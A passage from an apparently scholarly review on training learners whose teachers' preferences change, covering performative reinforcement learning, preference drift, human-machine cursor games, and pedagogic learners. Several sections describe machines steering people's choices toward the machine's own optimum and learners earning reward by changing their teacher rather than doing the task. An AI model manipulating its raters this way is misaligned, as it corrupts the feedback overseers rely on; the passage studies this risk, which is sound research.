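Mandal shows with an example that some such limit is unavoidable. The learner must survive a series of steps, choosing between two actions at each. In version A of the environment, the first action is always safe and the second is risky, while in version B the reverse is true. The environment switches to whichever version the current policy survives less well. Suppose there are ten steps, the risky action fails 20% of the time, and the learner chooses almost evenly between the two actions. It survives all ten steps about 35% of the time. If each version occurs half the time, always taking the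 first action would mean surviving every time in A and 11% of the time in B, or about 55% on average. But a small shift towards either action doesn't help, because the gain in one version cancels the loss in the other. Mandal calls this local stability and proves that training can always reach it, however the environment responds to the policy.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward in the environment it produces. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies and compares their results. They prove that it reaches the optimum in a reasonable time if the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every situation often enough, and a reward for varied behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. With a human teacher, this would amount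 to testing how the person reacts to different policies and keeping the one that earns the most reward, including any reward gained by changing the teacher.

A stable policy can be bad even when the teacher never changes. Fido's owner gave him biscuits by a fixed rule under which pacing back and forth earned the most. If Fido maximises reward by pacing, his policy is performatively stable. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) reports a similar problem in RLHF when the reward model keeps learning from the outputs of the policy it trains. A policy trained without accounting for its effect on the reward model converges to a misaligned equilibrium.

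### Preferences that drift for other reasons

Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as news events or a change in who gives the ratings. The usual remedy is to give old labels less weight.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add such a discount to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. Each comparison counts for slightly less with every time step. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, which they used in most of their language model experiments, a comparison made 50 steps ago has about 8% of the weight of a new one.

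They prove an error bound for a simplified class of policies. If the total change in preferences is fixed, the bound falls as the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods achieve an inverse square root when preferences don't change. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. If preferences keep moving at a constant speed, the total change grows in proportion to the data and the bound stops shrinking, so the guarantee depends on the standard slowing down, as it does with the converging teacher.

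Son and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. In one experiment, the preferences in the training data shifted gradually from those of survey respondents in the US to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other experiments, the labels switched abruptly from one automatic judge to another. The discounted method's advantage was as much as 20% when the switch came late and affected most of the labels. When the preferences didn't change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

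All of this drift was simulated and did not depend on the model being trained. In one set of experiments, the researchers also used the date of the switch to set the discount, but they would not know that date if a real teacher's standard changed unannounced.

Discounting old labels makes the learner's estimates noisier when a teacher is merely inconsistent, as the researchers who rated the same ideas twice may have been. For a simple average, a discount of 0.95 reduces noise only as much as 39 steps of equally weighted labels would, however many more the learner has stored. *PEARL* (2026) limits this problem by adapting to each user separately and exploring more with those whose feedback it has been predicting badly. It could also explore more with a noisy user whose preferences are fixed, since their feedback is hard to predict too.

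Other results depend on how many times preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly offers a pair of options and sees only which one wins. With K options, T rounds and S changes in preference, their bound on dynamic regret grows roughly as √(SKT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.06 per round for 10 options, 10,000 rounds and 4 changes. With 1,000 changes it is about 1 per round, which guarantees nothing if regret per round cannot exceed 1.

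Learning can be much faster when feedback is more informative. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a learner that corrects itself at its first error after each change in the teacher's standard makes a number of mistakes proportional to the number of changes. The proof assumes that one piece of feedback is enough to identify the right action. A learner that never uses feedback on its actions can keep making mistakes at a constant rate after a single change.

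Low regret doesn't always show that a learner has understood the person. *PREFER* (2026) bounds the regret of a system that writes personalised summaries of reviews, and the bound grows with the total movement in the user's preferences. But this regret measures loss on the feedback the system received. The paper notes that proving that the system estimates preferences accurately would need stronger assumptions about how feedback reflects what the user wants.

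### Matching the theorem to the teacher

These results use only the teacher's labels, rewards or comparisons, so they do not distinguish a moving standard from a revised mental model. Convergence depends on whether these signals settle, how much they change, and whether they respond to the learner.

| Result | Changes it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Balakrishna and colleagues | Any change, whatever its cause | The teacher must settle |
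| Perdomo and colleagues | Responses to the current model | The response must be weak and gradual |
| Farina and Perdomo | Any response to present or past models | The guarantee is for a mixture or sequence of models, not the last one |
| Mandal | Any response of the rewards to the current policy | The transitions must hardly change |
| Son and colleagues | Drift unrelated to the learner, sudden or gradual | The total change must have a known limit |

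The practitioners who changed their criteria while grading tweets were reacting to outputs they had already read, and nobody knows whether their criteria would have stopped changing. Of these results, only Farina and Perdomo's version for responses to past models would clearly apply to them, and it would not show that the final criteria were better than the first ones.

How fast a learner should forget also depends on why the teacher's standard changes. For the learner with one adjustable number, a discount of 0.95 on old targets is the same as moving 5% of the way to each new target. Forgetting faster helps the learner keep up with preferences that drift on their own, but it can make training unstable when the teacher overcorrects. When b is −2, this happens if old targets keep less than a third of their weight from one round to the next.

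Developers could distinguish the two cases by showing the teacher a batch of outputs from an earlier version of the learner. If the teacher's standard returns to roughly what it was when that version was current, the teacher is responding to the learner. If the standard doesn't change back, it probably moved for some other reason, although a teacher who remembers the newer outputs could give the same result.

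## Two adaptive parties as a game

The proofs about moving standards assume that the teacher follows a rule for responding to the learner's behaviour. But a teacher can also learn how the learner reacts and use that knowledge. In the formality example, a teacher who notices that the model moves only halfway to each target could ask for twice the change they want. Each side then acts on what it expects from the other. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on someone else's decisions, can predict how the two will end up behaving.

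### Equilibria when costs differ

If only one party adapts, we would expect it to find its lowest cost. When two parties with different costs both adapt, each controls only part of what determines those costs, so in general they can't both reach their minimum. An equilibrium is a pair of actions that neither party has a reason to change, given what it assumes about the other. Different assumptions lead to different equilibria. Learners don't always reach one, and *Game theory, learning, and control systems* notes that two learners may fail to converge or even behave chaotically.

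Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which four kinds of equilibrium lie at different points. The person chooses a number h by moving a cursor, and the machine chooses a number m. Their costs are:

c<sub>H</sub> = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c<sub>M</sub> = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person would most like h to be 0.1 and m to be 0.7, while the machine's cost is lowest when both are 0. The machine's best response to any h is m = h, and the person's best response to any m is h = m/3 − 2/15.

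At a Nash equilibrium, each side's action is the best reply to the other's action, taken as fixed. Performative stability is a similar idea applied to a model and the data it brings about. In this game, the two best-reply formulas hold together only when h and m are both −0.2.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads and knows how the other will reply. A person who knows that the machine will copy them can pick the best point where h = m, which is 0.2.

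In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side has a conjecture about how the other's action changes in response to its own. Both conjectures are correct, and both sides act optimally on them. Here the machine moves up by 1.35 units for every unit the person moves up, and the person moves down by about 0.54 for every unit the machine moves up.

The leader in a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium commits to a rule for responding to the follower, chosen so that the follower's best choice suits the leader. If the machine follows the rule m = 5h/11, the person's best choice is 0, so the machine also plays 0, which is its optimum.

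The costs in the table follow from the two formulas.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

Earlier, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game through movement alone, and most pairs reached Nash equilibria. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions instead.

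### Faster machines let people lead

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments online, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants saw a bar whose height showed their current cost and had to keep the bar as short as possible. They could not see the machine's action. In the first experiment, the researchers reversed left and right at random between trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

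In that experiment, the machine used gradient descent on its own cost, moving a fraction α of the way towards the person's current position at each step. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α. The machine stayed at −0.2, its part of the Nash equilibrium, when α was 0, and copied the person immediately when α was 1. At 0.003, the lowest value above zero, it would have taken almost four seconds to cover half the distance to a stationary cursor, assuming it updated with each of the 60 samples recorded per second.

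As the machine adapted faster, people's actions shifted from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point that favours them as leader. At the slowest rate, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction. At the fastest rate, the reverse was true. A group of 20 people might be too small to detect a modest difference from either prediction, but the direction of the shift is clear.

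Suppose both sides are at the Nash point and the person moves from −0.2 to −0.1. The person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149 if the machine stays where it is, so they have a reason to move back. But if the machine follows them, their cost falls to 0.116 and they have a reason to keep going. A machine that adapts quickly lets the person see this benefit before they give up on the move.

Simple gradient steps on both sides would not produce the shift. A person following the gradient would adjust h to lower their cost, treating m as fixed, and would stop only where h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine would stop only where m = h. Both conditions hold only at the Nash point, whatever the step sizes, so a faster machine could change how quickly the pair converged, or whether they converged at all, but not where they could settle. At the Stackelberg point, the slope of the person's cost with m fixed is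 still 0.27, so a person following the gradient would move away.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the shift with a simulated person in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. The simulated person tries two nearby actions, lets the machine take ten steps in response to each, and moves towards the action with the lower cost, without calculating this slope. Real participants may have done something similar, but the simulation shows only that such a strategy would be enough to produce the shift.

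### Better information and worse outcomes

The same study repeated the first experiment with people, using games in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. Thirty people played each version, and the outcome again moved from Nash to Stackelberg as the machine adapted faster. The same laboratory ran both experiments, so this is not an independent replication. *Scientific Reports* published a later version of the original study in August 2025.

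Isa and colleagues gave another 30 people a more detailed display, with a grid of 49 dots around the cursor shaded to show the cost function's value at each nearby position if the machine's action didn't change. Outcomes shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, which generally meant giving up some of the benefit of leading.

The display may have encouraged people to ignore the machine's reaction, since none of the dots reflected it. But the researchers recorded only 24 samples per second in this version, versus 60 in the other. If the machine updated once per sample in both, it adapted two and a half times more slowly in real time, which would push outcomes in the same direction. Running both displays at the same sampling rate would separate the two explanations.

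### Modelling people and steering them

In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine estimated how the person would react to its actions. It began by copying the person. In each pair of 20-second trials, it followed the same rule but added a constant to its action in the second trial. The ratio of the change in the person's action, h, to the change in the machine's action, m, gave an estimate of the person's response. The machine then adopted the rule that would be best if this response stayed the same.

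Over ten rounds, the two sides' rules moved towards the consistent conjectures equilibrium. The shift was statistically significant in the rules but not in the actions. The machine's estimates of people's responses did not differ significantly from the theory's predictions, but accurate estimates did not help it, because it learned how people responded to one rule and then changed the rule, which changed their responses. At the predicted equilibrium, the machine's cost is more than twice its starting value, while the person's is a quarter lower.

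In the third experiment, the machine learned by trial and error how strongly to respond to the person's movements. It used a slightly different strength in each trial of a pair, compared the two values of its own cost function, and adjusted the strength in the direction that lowered the value. It did not need to estimate what the person wanted.

This steered people towards the machine's optimum. By the tenth round, their actions had shifted significantly in that direction, and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum. The strength of the machine's response had not fully reached the predicted 5/11, so it got most of the benefit without finding the exact rule. People still chose well given how the machine responded, but the machine had changed which choice was best for them. A learner could exploit its teacher's adaptation in the same way.

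Participants' predicted cost at the machine's optimum is 20% higher than when they lead, but a third lower than at the Nash point. Being steered was therefore worse for them than playing with a machine that quickly copied them, but better than playing with one that never moved.

A machine can use similar tests to help the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost to minimize, but only the person could see it. The machine kept its action fixed in one trial and changed it along with the person's in another, then used the difference between the trials to update its estimate of the best pair of actions.

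In the simplest version, the machine's remaining error should in theory halve with every round after the first. Using 20-second rounds, the researchers tested eight starting points with ten people each, and the estimates approached the optimum about as quickly as the simulation predicted. They also converged in three versions with more numbers to control, each with 20 people. The machine did this without working out the person's cost function, so a learner may be able to serve someone's goal without first describing it. However, the cost was fixed and simple, and the researchers had told people to minimise it.

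### Interfaces in which both sides learn

Co-adaptive interfaces test these ideas in tasks closer to everyday use. An algorithm called a decoder turns signals from the user's brain or muscles into commands for a device. The user learns to produce signals that work while the decoder learns to interpret them. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that common methods for adapting a decoder require knowing which movement the user intends, which is often unclear outside the laboratory.

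Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, had people follow a target on a screen with a cursor controlled by their muscle activity. Their tracking improved regardless of the decoder's initial settings. The decoder's learning rate affected performance and could disrupt co-adaptation. Penalizing the decoder's "effort" changed how much effort users made but not how well they performed.

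The same team published related work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Samuel Burden, who also worked on the cursor games, suggests in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that a rehabilitation device could use such effects to prompt movements that are hard to explain to a patient.

In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) argues that this work measures how the whole system changes without isolating the user's part. The team estimates the user's strategy by fitting a linear relation between what is on the screen and what the muscles do. Waggoner constructs a user whose strategy changes without changing this estimate.

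The proof therefore shows that the method can miss real adaptation. Waggoner also says that it can find adaptation where there is none, though this requires a further assumption, such as a user whose response is nonlinear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's effort equals the cursor's distance from the target up to 10 and stays at 10 beyond that. The fitted slope is 0.5 if a poor decoder leaves the cursor 20 away and 1 if a better decoder keeps it within 10, although the user hasn't changed. Waggoner mainly proposes adding random changes to the decoder, which would make the user's response easier to see.

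The speed of adaptation also matters for brain interfaces. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, retraining the whole decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let users develop skills much as they would with a fixed decoder. The review also describes models in which co-adaptive systems can become unstable when the two learning rates are badly matched. In the first cursor game, by contrast, the fastest machine was best for the person. It always copied them by the same simple rule, so they had only one thing to learn, whereas a decoder that changes every day alters the mapping the user has already learned.

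Adaptation on both sides may not raise the best possible performance. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't do better than a user who learns optimally with the best fixed decoder. Co-adaptation can still be useful when nobody knows the best decoder in advance.

A machine can sometimes adapt to a person within seconds. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that helped 20 people with wrist movements while estimating each person's cost function. For one representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds.

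Learning a joint skill takes longer. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), a person and a learning robot tilted a tray to roll a ball through a maze into a hole. The person controlled one direction of tilt and the robot the other, so neither could succeed alone. Seven people each played 80 trials of at most 40 seconds. The robot started with a policy that an expert had trained for about 15 minutes, and updated it after every trial.

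The average success rate rose during training and began to level off towards the end, after less than an hour of play. But when people later played with the robot policies they had helped to train, three did consistently well, two moderately well and two badly. One of the last two matched the best results in the experiment when playing with a policy that somebody else had trained.

That person evidently had the skill to play well, and both sides wanted the same outcome, so two learners can settle into poor habits even when their goals don't conflict. In a pilot with ten people, the five who did worse with their robot than with a human expert reached the goal at most once in roughly the first 100 seconds of play. The robot received a reward only when the ball went in, so it had little to learn from early on. The study did not test a robot that stopped learning while the person continued, so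 it can't show how much of the improvement came from each side.

### Simulated partners in Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) argue that alignment research should let people and AI adapt to each other instead of treating human preferences as fixed. Their method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts at a navigation task, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. Both conditions used simulated human partners.

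The task took place on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI moved but could see only the nine squares around it, while its partner saw the whole map and sent short messages such as directions and numbers. Both were neural networks trained to succeed as a team. The method could change how the partner communicated, but it penalised either network for straying too far from its starting policy. Real people might refuse to change, misunderstand the new messages, or have goals of their own.

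The comparison doesn't isolate the value of mutual adaptation, because Li and Song also removed other parts of their method from the one-way condition. These were the AI's system for developing messages, an automatic instructor, and a component that matched the two networks' internal representations. Removing any of these could have caused the difference. Li and Song also report that mutual adaptation was 230% higher with their method, which is unsurprising because the partner in the one-way condition had fixed behaviour.

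The paper's tests of individual settings also complicate its main result. The most successful variant in those tests reached the goal only 15.6% of the time, and the main text doesn't explain why this is so far below 85.5%. The study shows that two programs can learn to communicate better when both can change, but it provides no direct evidence about people.

### From a displayed cost to a teacher's goal

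Participants in the cursor games were minimising a quantity that the researchers had chosen and displayed continuously, not training an agent. The display made it easy to discover how the machine reacted, but teachers rarely have one. The people who trained reward-maximising dogs might have changed their rewards sooner if a bar had shown how far each dog was from learning to enter the house.

The effect of speed probably carries over best. Teachers can learn to lead only if they see the learner respond. A robot that learns after the session is like the machine that stayed at −0.2, because the teacher can adjust to its current behaviour but can't find out how it will react. This fits the finding that people taught virtual dogs more efficiently when the dogs responded quickly to feedback.

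The participants could not change the machine's cost function, but a teacher can change a learner's objective by choosing what to reward. A teacher who notices a conflict between the learner's objective and their own can remove it by changing the rewards. Steering of the kind seen in the third experiment becomes a risk when the learner can earn more reward by changing the teacher's behaviour than by doing the task.

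All the equilibria above also depend on costs staying fixed. The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded tweets, so researchers would have to know how the criteria changed before they could calculate an equilibrium. In a closer test of the theory, researchers would pay people according to a learner's final performance on a known task, and vary how quickly the learner responds to their feedback. If the results carry over, people who train the faster learner should discover how it reacts and change their feedback to take advantage of those reactions.

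## Learners that assume they are being taught

Most of the learners described so far take their teacher's signals at face value. A learner can instead assume that the teacher chose each signal to teach it something. It can then also learn from the signals the teacher could have chosen but didn't.

### One demonstration, two conclusions

Suppose a person shows a delivery robot how to cross a park. The robot knows that the pavement is fine but not whether it may drive on the grass, and both routes are equally short. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use an example like this to describe a recursion:

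1. A literal teacher just walks across the park. If the grass is fine, they are equally likely to take either route. If it is off limits, they take the pavement.
2. A literal learner works out the rule by assuming that the teacher is literal.
3. A pedagogic teacher anticipates this inference. If the grass is fine, they always walk on it, because that leaves the learner in no doubt.
4. A pedagogic learner assumes that the teacher is pedagogic, so it interprets a walk on the pavement as a sign that the grass is off limits.

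Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner starts out 80% sure that the grass is fine, and the teacher takes the pavement. For a literal learner, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the grass is fine:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.67

The literal learner still concludes that the grass is fine. A pedagogic learner reasons that a pedagogic teacher would have used the grass if it were fine, so it replaces the 0.5 with 0 and concludes that the grass is off limits.

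If the grass really is fine in 80% of parks, the four pairings get the rule right this often:

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher | 80% | 100% |
| Literal teacher | 80% | 60% |

The literal learner guesses that the grass is fine whatever it sees. The pedagogic learner never makes a mistake with a pedagogic teacher, but a literal teacher misleads it by staying on the pavement in a park where the grass is fine.

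### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

People change their demonstrations when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first presented in 2016, in which 60 online participants moved through a grid to a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, giving eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned only the points they scored themselves. Others also earned whatever another person would score on a different grid after watching them.

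People who were teaching walked over a wider variety of safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task, yet the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It learned the rules better from the people who were teaching, although it assumed everyone was just doing the task.

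### A game in which only the teacher knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as part of a game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number, θ, that only the person knows. The robot's mistakes lower the reward for both, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the game does not directly reward teaching or learning.

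In their example, the person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two of one item or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot expects the person to make whatever is worth most:

| The person makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Worth |
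|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. This trade is worthwhile whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so an expert's ordinary behaviour isn't always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects the expert to behave that way.

The optimal joint solution, the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner could compute both policies, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow one.

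A robot can't assume that the person has worked out the same solution, because there may be several. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to get the red object would work just as well mathematically if both sides expected it, but people tend to settle on matching the colours.

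Fisac and colleagues also solved a version of the game in which the person usually picks the better action. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, a pedagogic person and a pedagogic robot cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person acted as if the robot already knew the recipe and the robot interpreted their actions literally. With a much more erratic person, the success rates were 29% and 24%. The simulated people always behaved as the robot's model assumed, so these results show how much pedagogy could help if the model were right.

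Such games quickly become hard to solve. The earlier method considers every way to assign the person an action for each goal. With four actions each for the person and the robot, and ten goals, that makes about 4 million combinations per step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduce this to the robot's four actions by calculating how the person would respond to each of the robot's plans. In their solutions, too, the simulated person sometimes takes a worse action because it signals the goal more clearly.

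### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

Milli and Dragan ask which assumption is safer when a learner doesn't know what kind of teacher it has. Let U(teacher, learner) be the payoff that the two share. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof starts with a pedagogic teacher and a pedagogic learner and switches one of them at a time. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic teacher, so switching to a literal learner can't help. A pedagogic teacher adapts to the literal learner, and the proof assumes that this does no harm, so switching to a literal teacher can't help either. Finally, the literal learner is the best response to a literal teacher, so switching back to a pedagogic learner can't help. In the park, the payoffs for these four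 pairs are 100%, 80%, 80% and 60%, in that order.

The ordering favours the literal learner in the worst case, where it gets 80% in the park example and the pedagogic learner gets 60%. The ordering doesn't show which learner does better on average, because it doesn't include the size of the gaps. In the park example, using the wrong learner for either type of teacher lowers the result by 20 percentage points, so the pedagogic learner is the better choice if more than half of teachers are pedagogic.

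To test the theory on people, Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to a literal and a pedagogic learner. Each learner began by treating the eight sets of rules as equally likely, updated its beliefs after every step and then guessed the most probable set. Earlier work had tuned the learners' models of the teacher to match how people demonstrate.

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Pairing the pedagogic learner with people who were teaching should in theory give the best results, but the literal learner did slightly better with those people. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that assuming pedagogy brought no benefit. The pedagogic learner did better than the literal one when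 the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the models exactly, so the problem was how real people departed from the model.

The participants had no chance to adapt to either learner. They believed that they were teaching another person, and they never saw a response.

### Do people vary too much?

Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how pedagogic they are. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching, and the literal model better described the rest. When they made 30% of their simulated teachers literal, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

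They also modelled each person as switching between literal and pedagogic choices from step to step. The pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time when every simulated teacher was equally likely to choose either way, but its accuracy again fell to 90% when the proportion of each type of choice varied between teachers as much as it did among the real participants.

The researchers point out that this explanation is incomplete, because a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still outperform the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that neither kind of mixture captures.

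The mixed model predicted people's behaviour much better, but giving it to the pedagogic learner did not improve the learner's guesses. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting demonstrations and worse at inferring goals. In their example, the better predictor makes the observed demonstrations four times as likely but gives the true goals a lower probability. But the example depends on the learner treating two goals as equally common when one occurs twice as often in the data. If the learner knew the true proportions, the better predictor would also infer the goals better.

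They suggest helping the person become more pedagogic, perhaps by using simpler robots that are easier to teach. The ordering supports this, because a pedagogic teacher never makes a literal learner worse off. They did not test the idea, but people did teach better when Cakmak and Thomaz told them how to choose examples. The learner can also help by reporting to the teacher what it has already learned, as in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*.

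### A literal learner that nobody can correct

Literal learners have a weakness of their own, which the park example also shows. The teacher avoided the grass, and the literal learner still thought that the grass was fine. If it starts with a probability b that the grass is off limits, one walk on the pavement raises this to:

2b / (1 + b)

The result is below one half whenever b is below one third. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) derives the same formula for a robot that helps a person build with blocks, and calls the limit an "inference ceiling".

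In their game, the person adds a block to a half-finished structure and the robot then adds another. One shape has both blocks at the side, and the other has one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot thinks this is less than one-third likely. If the person puts a block at the side, the literal robot puts its own on top. If the person puts one on top, the robot puts its own at the side, so the person gets the wrong shape either way.

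A pedagogic robot avoids this because it assumes that anyone who wants a block on top will put it there themselves. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for another one at the side, whatever its prior beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the optimal joint solution if each goal has its own signal, signalling carries no penalty and both sides are perfectly rational.

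They argue that this answers the worry about pedagogic learners, because people gain more control over what the robot does even if its model of them is inaccurate. But a person who wants one block at the side and one on top can reasonably start with the side, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape. People would first have to discover the convention, and the study used only calculations and simulated partners. The ceiling also matters less when the teacher can repeat a demonstration. In the park, the literal learner would be two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits after three walks on the pavement.

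### Teacher-aware learners with real people

The best evidence that people can benefit from a learner that expects to be taught comes from Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*. Their learner uses gradient descent, and its teacher picks the most helpful example from a small batch, much as in the theory of machine teaching. An ordinary learner takes a step based on the chosen example alone. The teacher-aware learner adds a further step in proportion to:

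g<sub>chosen</sub> − ḡ

Here g<sub>chosen</sub> is the gradient for the chosen example, and ḡ is the average gradient across the batch, weighted toward the examples the learner would expect a helpful teacher to pick. The difference shows how the chosen example differs from the alternatives. The researchers prove that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as an ordinary one if the chosen example is more useful than the runner-up and the learner relies strongly enough on the teacher's choice.

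Twenty university students then taught both kinds of learner which tiles on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, they saw the learner's current estimates and chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every measure (p < 0.01), though not as well as when a program taught it. When a program picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it interpreted the random arrows as deliberate choices.

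These teachers were easier to interpret than the people in the coloured-tile experiment. They chose from a short list that the learner could also see, the researchers had asked them to be helpful, and they could watch the effect of each choice. Part of the advantage may also come from larger steps. In a similar task with a program as the teacher, the reported multiplier on the extra step was 50 times the ordinary learning rate. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had also tuned the ordinary learner's rate.

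A learner can also pick up its teacher's habits through practice. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained an assistant and a simulated teacher together in a fruit-collecting game. Only the teacher knew whether to collect lemons or plums, and both received the same reward. In related versions of the game, the assistant learned to follow the teacher until one of the teacher's moves revealed the goal, or to move into the teacher's view when it needed an answer.

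Ten people then took the teacher's place and played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a significant improvement. The simulated teacher had scored 4.6 with its assistant. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout; the average score in the rest was 4.7. Woodward and colleagues blame co-adaptation during training, which had tuned the assistant to its simulated partner's habits. In one version of the game, the two always set off in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

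Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, based their simulated partner on real behaviour. Their assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. The researchers recorded five people building houses, half the time with an experienced player's help, and compared eight models of how people build. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of the recordings.

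The researchers then had people build the same house alone and with different helpers. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks too, so it had learned to treat a small correction as a message about the whole plan. The researchers did not have to decide in advance whether people are literal or pedagogic, because the assistant learned how to respond from a model of how people behave. But that model stayed fixed during training, so it could not represent how people's behaviour might change after weeks with the same assistant.

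## When the learner changes its teacher

The Minecraft assistant trained with a simulated partner whose habits never changed. When the teacher is a person, training can favour behaviour that changes the teacher over behaviour that does the task better. In the cursor games, a machine steered people's actions to its own optimum, and a learner that people rate could steer their judgement in a similar way.

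### Whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, to the usual situations and actions. A cognitive state covers anything about a person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. An action can change the person as well as the situation, so the transition rule covers both:

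T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ.

An ordinary decision process has a single reward function to judge every step. Here someone has to choose which of the person's judgements to use. Over H steps, three of the options are:

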